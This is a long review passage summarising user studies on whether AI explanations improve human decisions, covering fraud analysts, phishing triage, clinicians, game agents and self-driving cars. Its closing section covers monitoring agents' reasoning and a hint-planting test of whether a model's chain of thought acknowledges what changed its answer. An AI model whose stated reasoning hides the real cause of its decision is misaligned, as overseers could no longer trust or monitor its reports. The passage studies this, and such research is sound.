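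One chatbot had people use buttons and menus. A second did the same but steered them towards the three features they had said mattered most to their own first decision, an idea that He and colleagues took from evaluative AI. The third used GPT-4 and let people type any question.

| | Minutes for the whole study | Switched to right advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Correct decisions |
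|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with menus | 52 | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot that steered people | 45 | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 | 62 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

The GPT-4 chatbot nearly tripled the time people needed, and its users were the worst at resisting wrong advice. Part of the extra time came from the design, since users of the menu-driven chatbots had to view at least two explanations before ending each conversation. Steering people towards their own reasons made no significant difference, but this only partly tested evaluative AI because the system still gave a recommendation.

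In their abstract, He and colleagues report that conversation improved understanding, but their test of that hypothesis did not support it. People rated their understanding about the same with the menu-driven chatbots as with the dashboard. The researchers also compared the features people considered most important with SHAP's ranking, and users of the GPT-4 chatbot matched that ranking significantly less well than the other groups that received explanations. Ratings of how clear, complete, coherent and useful the explanations were did not differ significantly, so the extra time did not clearly make people like the explanations more.

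The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. A fluent answer could strengthen that illusion, though they did not test this directly. They cite an earlier study by Slack and colleagues in which most participants preferred a conversational system and performed better with it, so the evidence on conversation is mixed. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and might explain the evidence better or persuade people more.

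Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, yet people given explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Answering first may reduce over-reliance but doesn't prevent it.

### Stakes, confidence and the wish to think hard

People checked more carefully when Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a larger reward in mazes, but Johnson (2026) found in *Raising the Stakes* that they checked less carefully when a mistake would be more serious. Participants examined X-rays of invented creatures and diagnosed a bone disease from combinations of symptoms. An AI gave them advice without explanations and was right about 28 of the 40 images. One group could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, but only with higher accuracy, and read that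 the disease was life-threatening.

The group with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis made with the AI's help, but was no more accurate and accepted more wrong advice. Extra effort helps in a maze because a person who keeps following the line will eventually know the answer. With an ambiguous X-ray, looking longer may only make someone less sure, and Johnson suggests that people under pressure then defer to the AI. The result comes from 52 people and needs repeating. The two groups also rated the task as equally important, so it is unclear how much the higher stakes changed what people felt.

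*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment with 288 people in which the AI's stated confidence had a larger effect. Participants judged eight loan applications without AI, with AI advice alone, or with AI advice and one of four kinds of explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds that people agreed with the AI by about 3.4, and people found those cases easier. Relying on the AI's confidence saves effort when it is a good guide to accuracy, but makes a confident mistake especially hard to catch.

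Feature-based explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in that experiment. Counterfactual explanations looked more promising, even though people found them harder to understand. Their benefit seemed larger on the loans that the AI got wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis. In the main test, their gain in accuracy missed the significance threshold that Cau and Spano had set in advance (p = 0.015 against 0.01).

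Some people enjoy hard thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. Remedies that demand effort might therefore help only some of a bank's analysts, and Buçinca and colleagues found some sign of this. On meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised accuracy in identifying the ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among the others. Choosing the best replacement as well was much harder, and only people high in the trait improved significantly (from 2% to 11%, against 3% to 6% for the others).

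de Jong and colleagues also report that the effects of partial explanations varied with need for cognition. Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, found no clear sign that it changed the benefit of drawn routes in their largest mazes, and Cau and Spano found no difference in accuracy or perceived difficulty between people high and low in the trait. Perhaps the trait matters mainly when a design demands extra thought, as forcing does. On this evidence, a bank would have little reason to choose a different display for each analyst on the basis of a personality questionnaire.

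## What happens when working analysts use explanations?

Most participants in these maze and loan experiments were recruited online. Explanations may affect working analysts differently, because a professional may already have noticed what an explanation points to. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 online participants sorted radiology reports into normal and abnormal, a task a radiologist could do without help. AI explanations improved the participants' performance.

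Analysts also work under time pressure, so an explanation has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes to read. Some of their mistakes are more serious than others. Missing a $5,000 fraud, for example, is far worse than delaying a $20 purchase. Analysts also often have information that the model lacks. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked inside a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible attacks on an organisation's computers. They found that decisions about alerts depended on local knowledge. An analyst might dismiss a warning about a foreign login, for instance, because she knows that the employee is travelling. Only tests with professionals doing their real task can account for all these conditions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests the strongest kind of evaluation.

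### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 payments

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test with three professional fraud analysts and real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each payment a risk score, and analysts review those it is uncertain about. The researchers selected 1,300 of these payments, half of them fraudulent.

The analysts first judged 200 payments from the payment data alone, then another 200 with the model's score as well. For the remaining 900, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. Every explanation listed the six most influential features in the same format, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

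| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6 | 27.0 | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7 | 31.1 | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 43.0 |

The score made the analysts a quarter faster but 11 points less accurate (p = 0.08, significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.10). Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but this difference could be due to chance. With every explanation method, accuracy remained below what the analysts had achieved with the data alone.

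These accuracy figures are low for professionals. Half the payments were fraudulent, so approving all of them would have been right 50% of the time, about as often as the analysts were right with the score. The analysts may have approved too many payments because they expected the much lower share of fraud they see at work.

### A more realistic repeat

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and payments they had not seen. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate among those the analysts review. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments. In two conditions the explanations were fake, listing either random features or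 irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, percent dollar regret:

PDR = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions

The researchers used the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts to estimate the gains and losses. Approving a legitimate payment of value v brings in 4v, made up of v now and 3v from the customer's later purchases. Blocking it costs 0.8v on average, because the customer might abandon the purchase or never return. Approving a fraudulent payment costs 3v.

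Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 85 × $400 = $34,000. If she blocks 10 legitimate payments and misses 8 frauds, she loses 10 × $80 + 8 × $300 = $3,200, a PDR of 9.4%. Approving everything would raise her accuracy from 82% to 85% but also raise the PDR to 13.2%, so accuracy is a poor guide to what the retailer wants.

| What the analysts saw | PDR (%) | Correct decisions (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Escalated (%) | Seconds per payment |
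|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 | 62.2 |

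The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, since the researchers added ten minutes for each one. Explanations then slowed the analysts by 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter, without improving their decisions. PDR did not differ significantly between any conditions, even when the researchers varied their cost estimates, and the real explanations did no better than the fake ones.

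The conditions always came in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain from the score. Practice cannot explain why the analysts became slower afterwards, although the first explanations may have taken longer to read because they were new. The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects on fraud detection. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and the analysts caught roughly eight fewer with SHAP than with the score alone. That difference could be due to chance, or the explanations could have made the analysts somewhat worse at catching fraud.

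Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast their result with a significant gain from explanations in the earlier experiment, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that this gain was not significant. So neither experiment showed that explanations make analysts more accurate than the score alone. The score reduced accuracy in the original experiment but increased it in the repeat, so in the repeat there was no loss of accuracy for explanations to offset. The realistic fraud rate may be responsible for this change, but the researchers changed several things at once.

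### What the fraud analysts wanted

The analysts said they were sure of their decision more often with explanations, on 27% of payments with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. Yet they did not escalate fewer payments, and PDR was highest with LIME, though not significantly so. They also noticed that the fake explanations were bad, and rated the information on the screen lower than when they saw only the payment data, but their decisions were no worse.

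Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed all three analysts afterwards. One used the explanations as pointers to data worth a closer look, but read them carefully only if they kept agreeing with the analyst's own experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and so worked much faster. The third double-checked the explanations and expected to speed up as their trust grew. The experiment may have caused at least some of this checking, because the analysts had fewer payments to review in the time than they would at work.

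The analysts instead wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the payment data or compare with their team's usual practice. This request is close to Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets a person check the answer. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments. One analyst suggested putting all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling.

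The analysts also pointed out that managers often change their priorities, for instance by asking for faster reviews around Black Friday, so no single measure captures their job. At work they receive regular feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment did not provide. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better.

### Security and intelligence analysts

A much larger trial tested 167 professional security analysts on phishing, in which attackers send emails designed to steal passwords or deliver harmful files. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, evaluated a product of his own employer, Microsoft. Its AI agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious, under one of three conditions:

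- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
- 59 saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, without knowing that an AI had ordered them.
- 56 saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts, and could open a short written reason for each.

Bono estimates that analysts with the agent's verdicts and reasons would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts skip every email it classifies as harmless, as they do with the actual product. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the estimate falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping emails and the rest from the verdicts and reasons together.

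Bono tested how analysts handle the agent's mistakes by giving each of them a malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless, with a plausible reason attached. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for those without AI. The analysts who saw the verdicts were not significantly more likely to accept a false alarm (54% against 48%).

Bono concludes that there is little point in having analysts check emails that the agent considers harmless, because they tend to agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had missed. Without the check, they would have missed these too. Whether the time saved is worth missing them depends on how often the agent misses an attack and how much damage an attack does. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts,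 because no group saw the verdicts alone.

Few studies of security tools involve this many professionals. Half of the 24 participants in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) were graduate students, and *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a user study with non-experts and leaves testing with real analysts to future work. The researchers in the security operations centre built a tool for working analysts, who had the option of using it for four months. It gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, but the analyst makes the decision. Such a tool is closer to what the fraud analysts asked for than a list of feature scores is.

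There is very little evidence on intelligence analysts, even though Gunning's original example was an intelligence analyst. There seems to be no recent public experiment on whether explanations help working intelligence analysts make better decisions. Security analysts are probably the closest substitute, since they also sort through many alerts with incomplete information. But a fraud analyst learns of a mistake when a customer disputes a charge, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out whether a report was right, and would then have fewer chances to learn which explanations to ignore.

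### Clinicians

Doctors generally say they want explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists who assessed lung cancer scans were more willing to adopt an AI with any of three kinds of explanation than one with none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of medical imaging. Of the 33 that directly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect doctors from the AI's mistakes, and two found that they did.

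The review also lists 23 of 34 studies as showing better diagnoses, but this count overstates the benefit of explanations. One of the 23 tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map accompanied it. Almost all of the gain came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points added with the map could be due to chance. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients but did not change their diagnoses.

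Ud Din and colleagues consider examples and counterfactuals more promising than heat maps. However, the study they rank as the strongest evidence for this found gains in trust and satisfaction, not in diagnosis, and its 118 participants were not medical experts. Two studies did report that clinicians diagnosed more accurately, but they had only 10 and 16 participants.

The clearest measured benefit is in skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The AI's explanations named visual signs that dermatologists use and marked where those signs appeared. Accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and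 confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist, and while 34 of them improved, 20 did worse. They all judged the same images first without explanations and then with them, so a second look may have helped. The researchers think this unlikely because doctors remember few of the medical images they see, but a group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether it did.

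Language models can give doctors written explanations instead of maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats of these explanations in a randomised experiment with radiologists, who made 2,020 assessments. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where some of the researchers work, step-by-step explanations helped most, while short answers and bare lists could lead to misplaced confidence.

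A model can also cite sources that a doctor can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 written dermatology questions each, before and after seeing a model's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though no group saw the answers without citations. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer:

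| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer after a wrong one | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Physicians had good reason to trust answers with supportive sources, because the model was right on 93% of those questions and only 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually gave up their own correct answer. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source.

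## Do explanations help people predict and assess autonomous systems?

A doctor uses an explanation to judge one diagnosis, but a drone operator needs explanations to predict what the drone will do next time or to find faults in how it makes decisions. Most experiments on these uses involve games, because researchers can choose the agent's goal and show every participant the same decisions.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

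In 2019, Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people, using the strategy game they had built. At each decision, the agent must use its tank to attack one of four surrounding objects. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its allies. None of the participants was studying computer science or had taken an AI course, but 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

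For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. The explanations came after the prediction, so they could only help participants predict later decisions, as with a debriefing after a drone's flight.

At the end, people described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers graded the descriptions mainly on whether they contained four basic facts, including that the agent tries to maximise its score. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = .005), but this doesn't show that both together work better than reward bars alone. When the groups were pooled, people who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who hadn't (p = .012). The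 same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = .086).

Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed the misleading penalties that the agent predicted for harming its allies had also seen reward bars. Saliency maps may also have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but the evidence is weak. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants, so a split of 10 to 5 could easily be due to chance.

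Better descriptions did not bring consistently better predictions. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation, and no group improved over the 14 decisions.

| Situation | Decisions | How well people predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The choice was easy to guess | 4 | At least 75% were right without any explanation |
| A simple rule could be enough, such as "attack the weakest enemy" | 3 | People without explanations did best, and people with both did worst |
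| The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | 2 | No group did better than guessing (25%) |
| The agent left an ally in danger and attacked an enemy elsewhere | 1 | Only 19 people were right, about two thirds of whom had seen reward bars |

People who were given both saliency maps and reward bars had a lot to take in. At every decision, the two explanations together added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some tried to account for everything they had seen and ended up rejecting the obvious answer.

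Operators need an explanation least when the drone does what they would have done. In this experiment, explanations hindered people in some of the simpler situations and helped little in the most surprising ones. An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden both problems.

### Reviewing an agent step by step

The same research group at Oregon State University then tried a different kind of agent, one that searches ahead before it moves. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a comparison with 22 people in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. Half saw a diagram of the agent's search, with the moves it had considered and the situations it expected to follow. The others saw a reduced version without the predicted situations. People with the full diagram made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. However,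 the full diagram also gave them more to remark on, and the count doesn't show how many of the remarks were right.

While watching people use these explanations, the researchers noticed that they were doing two jobs at once. They had to form a mental model of the agent, and they also had to invent a method for forming it. The US Army has had such a method for assessing soldiers since the mid-1970s, a structured debriefing called the after-action review. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for a person assessing an AI agent:

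1. A facilitator explains the situation and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. Before watching a decision, the assessor says what should happen.
4. After watching it, the assessor describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened and studies the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor decides whether to let the agent make such decisions and what to change about them.
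7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision, the assessor draws general lessons about the agent.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether the review helps people find faults. They recruited 65 people who knew strategy games but had no background in AI. Everyone watched an agent lose a game based on StarCraft II, and the game paused at two decisions so they could look for problems in the agent's search diagram.

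The diagram contained ten known faults, all of them wrong predictions. In one, the agent expected its opponent to have two units of a certain type, although the opponent had a single building that could produce only one per round. In another, the agent estimated the chance of winning at over 99% for one move and 0.1% for an almost identical move. The faults had arisen naturally during training, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot tests rarely found the subtle ones.

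All participants saw the same explanations, predicted the agent's moves and described what it had done. Those who followed the review process also had to say why the agent acted as it did and what they would change. They worked through the diagram one row at a time and could label the problems they found.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
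| Recall (share of the ten faults found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that identified a fault) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The review improved both fault detection and precision, which is encouraging because a person who reported everything as a problem would find every fault but have very low precision. The review also helped with all ten faults.

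Khanna and colleagues write that people using the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but they base this on an odds ratio of 5.9. The odds of finding a fault are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, so a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of chances. If 8% of one group and 34% of another find a fault, the odds ratio is about 6, but the second group is only about four times as likely to find it. Measured by recall, the review roughly tripled the number of faults people found.

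How people are guided through an explanation may matter as much as what it contains, because a diagram like this doesn't show them what to compare. The impossible pair of units, for example, looks normal until somebody counts the buildings. Asking people why the agent did something and what should change gives them a reason to make such checks. In the group's earlier studies, the choice of question also affected how people thought about the agent. They mostly considered what it could do when asked what should happen next, and how it could do better when asked what they would change.

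People who labelled problems in terms of arithmetic, the game's rules or the agent's predictions also tended to find more faults (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54). Putting a problem into words may have helped them recognise it elsewhere, but people who were better at the task may also have written better labels.

The experiment tested the review as a whole, so it can't show which part helped. People using the review also spent significantly more time on the task, which may account for some of the benefit. They still missed more than three quarters of the faults, so an operator who approved an agent after one such session would probably have missed most of its faults.

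Step 6 covers the question that matters most to an operator, whether to let the agent make this kind of decision. Khanna and colleagues counted faults, so their results don't show whether the review helps people delegate more wisely.

### Recognising an agent's goal

An operator who knows what a drone is trying to achieve can predict its behaviour in situations he has never seen. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations reveal an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible.

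The researchers showed 100 people recruited online a moment from a game and an explanation, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions with each of four types of explanation. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct (%) | Correct when confident or very confident (%) | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
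| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0 | 57 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9 | 37 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7 | 28 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5 | 24 | 3.23 |

People clearly did better than guessing on all four goals only when they had the video. Their accuracy with it ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right. No more than nine did so with any other explanation, and about five would do so by guessing.

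One goal raised the reward forecast's average accuracy. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and 50.5% identified it correctly. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%.

The two methods that show future behaviour probably did better because a goal is easier to infer from a series of actions than from one. A step to the left might take Ms. Pac-Man towards a dot, away from a ghost or straight into one, so that step alone fits several goals. Seeing her next few moves rules some of them out. Similarly, the drone at the ridge might be saving its battery, avoiding bad weather or going back for another photograph, and seeing what it does next would narrow the possibilities.

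Saliency maps misled people. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume the network relies on what they would consider important if they had a given goal. If the network has learned to rely on something else, the map will point them to the wrong goal.

But the four methods also differ in form, which makes the advantage of showing the future less certain. Nobody read a text describing the next several moves, which would have separated the effect of looking ahead from that of watching a video. There was also no group that simply watched the agent play. The most successful explanation is itself a recording of the agent in action, so an operator might learn just as much about a drone's goals from well-chosen clips of its past flights.

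People were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, and only 38% of those answers were right. With the video, more confident answers were generally more accurate. With the sentence about the next action, people who were very confident were right only 21% of the time.

People's ratings of their confidence, their understanding and the ease of the task did not correlate with their accuracy. The video came first on all three ratings, but people rated the sentence as almost equally easy to understand, although it hardly helped them. The reward forecast came second for accuracy but last on every rating, so a development team that chose between the sentence and the forecast by asking users would pick the less helpful one.

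### Teams of robots and causal graphs

Boggess and colleagues tested explanations of how teams of robots behave, measuring both correct answers and ratings. In one study, 20 people used summaries of a team's behaviour to answer questions such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 questions right with the new summaries and 3.1 with an older method, designed for single agents, that showed a separate chart for each robot. In a second study, 21 people answered more "when", "why not" and "what" questions correctly with the new explanations than with older ones.

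The gains in the second study were very large, but each person answered only two questions of each type with each method. The older method can also leave out dependencies between robots' tasks, so people who used it may have lacked information they needed. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of that information than for the way the new method presents it. Neither study included a group without explanations.

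In the first study, the new summaries helped people answer correctly, but people rated them significantly higher only for completeness. Boggess and colleagues suspect this was because participants found the older method's flowcharts more familiar. In the second study, the new explanations scored higher on all seven ratings and led to more correct answers.

The evidence on causal graphs is more limited. Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced strategy-game players to try graphs the team had made of how numbers of units affect one another. The results were mostly ratings and comments, with average ratings above 4 out of 5 on most questions. One player said that discovering the same strategies by watching would normally take a long time. Another misread two arrows as a contradiction until the experimenter explained that they showed a trade-off between two types of unit.

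In the study's small prediction test, all eight players correctly predicted what would happen next when they had the graph for that moment, compared with four of the eight when they had SHAP values and could look back at earlier moments. Four players did better with the graph and none did worse, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125 on an exact test). Zhang and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it is a good reason to run a larger test.

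### Explanations and trust in self-driving cars

Researchers have often studied whether explanations make passengers trust self-driving cars. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) reports a study in which people said where they would sit in an ordinary car, a self-driving car, and a self-driving car that explains itself. Of those who chose a different seat once the car drove itself, 87.5% did so because they did not fully trust it and wanted to be able to take control. Of those who changed seats again when the car also gave explanations, 83.3% said they felt relieved and relaxed.

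These percentages exclude everyone who kept the same seat and are based on what people said they would do. They suggest that explanations can make passengers less anxious. Whether passengers should be less anxious depends on how well the car drives, and a relaxed passenger may be slower to notice that the car is about to run a red light.

Explanations can also be wrong. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) examined how errors in a car's spoken and visual explanations affect passengers, taking into account how difficult and dangerous the driving situation seemed. It concluded that explanations need to be accurate and suited to the situation to increase trust, reliance and confidence.

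DARPA's team at UC Berkeley studied a self-driving car that can take advice as well as explain its actions. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) built a system that describes what it sees in words, such as "the road is wet", and turns this into a command, such as "slow down", that guides the steering and speed. People can teach the system general rules of this kind during training, and it also accepts remarks about the current situation.

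In a driving simulator, the system failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking. It failed less often after the researchers gave it the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty people then rated their trust in the system. They trusted it slightly more when they saw its explanations than when they saw only how the car behaved, and considerably more when they also saw the car drive before and after it received advice.

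Being able to correct a machine may well make people more willing to use it. But the advice also improved the car's driving, so that it now stopped at red lights, and people may have been responding to the better driving. A fairer comparison would include a car that improved by the same amount without taking advice.

It is also unclear whether the extra trust was justified. Advice such as "the light is red" helps only if somebody notices the light in time to say so, and a passenger who trusts the car more may watch the road less. General rules taught in advance avoid this problem because nobody has to be watching when a rule applies.

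### From games to real operators

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) came closer to an operator's real work by testing explanations in an actual car. The researchers changed the last part of the car's planning network so that it scores every possible path using recognisable concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". In simulation, this changed driving quality by less than 1%. They then displayed each concept's probability on the dashboard while an experienced safety driver tested the car on a closed course or private lot.

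| What the car did | The driver's first explanation | What the display showed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before a pick-up zone | It was reacting to the zone | A high probability of "close to another vehicle" | The car drove on after the driver moved it away from some parked cars |
| Stopped beside a traffic cone | It was reacting to the cone | A peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", though no vehicle was there | The car stopped in the same place without the cone |
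| Stopped safely for a cyclist | It had taken the cyclist into account | A probability below 1% for "close to cyclist" | The planner had ignored the cyclist, and a separate backup system had stopped the car |

The cyclist case shows how an explanation can keep an operator from mistaking luck for competence. Someone who saw only the car's behaviour would have concluded that it handled cyclists well. The driver also noticed the display, and then began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist.

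These are three selected cases, and the safety driver had a researcher and an engineer in the car, so they don't show how often the display would help or mislead an ordinary driver. In tests on recorded driving data, only 23% of the concepts the system detected were actually present. The display can still be faithful to the planner, which acts on these mistaken detections, but a driver has to understand that it shows what the system detected and may be wrong about the road.

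Kenny and colleagues then had 120 people go through reconstructions of the same three events online. Those who saw the car's explanations agreed much less with the driver's mistaken first explanation than those who saw a generic one (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). The car's explanations directly contradicted the driver's, so the study mainly shows that people understood and believed what they read. Participants did not have to predict what the car would do elsewhere.

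Some findings from the games should carry over to operators. A single action can fit many goals, whether a student or a test pilot is watching, so an operator will usually need to see what the system does over time. Operators are also likely to misunderstand a system while feeling confident that they understand it, as people did with Ms. Pac-Man, although those who regularly see how their predictions turn out may become better at judging how accurate their predictions are.

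Other findings may not carry over. Anderson and colleagues warn that their results might not hold even in more complex strategy games. Their participants had two hours to learn a new game, a new display and an unfamiliar agent. An operator with months of training might easily handle the amount of information that overwhelmed them, but might also stop reading explanations that rarely contain anything new, as one of the fraud analysts did. A real drone also has far more than four options, and nobody can give its operator a complete list of its faults for checking a review.

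The largest gap is that none of the experiments tested how people decide what to delegate to an autonomous system. Participants were asked to predict moves, name goals, find faults or rate their trust, and only the safety driver's choice of speed came close. To test delegation, researchers could give trained operators a record of a drone's past flights, with explanations for half of the operators, and let each one choose which new missions to assign to the drone. They could then fly all the missions, including those the operators turned down, to see which group had judged the drone better.

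## Do language models' own explanations show why they acted?

Most systems explain themselves only after engineers attach a tool such as LIME or a set of reward bars. A language model writes its own explanations. It can recommend blocking a payment, or work through a long task as an agent, and in both cases it will give fluent reasons for what it did. Those reasons come in three forms:

- Reasoning written before the answer, or chain of thought. The model writes out steps and continues from them, much as a person continues a sum from the working on the page, so this text can affect the answer.
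- An account given afterwards, in the answer or in reply to a question. The model composes it once the decision exists, so it may be accurate but cannot have influenced the decision.
- Cited sources. A reader can use them to check whether the answer is right, but they don't show how the model reached it.

An analyst usually sees the model's answer, its stated reasons and any sources. Many products hide the chain of thought or show only a summary. An operator reviewing an agent may have its chain of thought as well as its action log. The first reader is often another AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers typically have one advanced agent review another's actions and reasoning text.

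### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers rarely know a model's real reasons, so they plant one and check whether the model reports it. Suppose a language model reviews 100 payments and clears them all. A researcher then adds a line to each file stating that a senior colleague suspects fraud, and the model now flags 30 of the payments. If the reasoning acknowledges the colleague's opinion in 12 of those 30 cases, the faithfulness rate is 40%:

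faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

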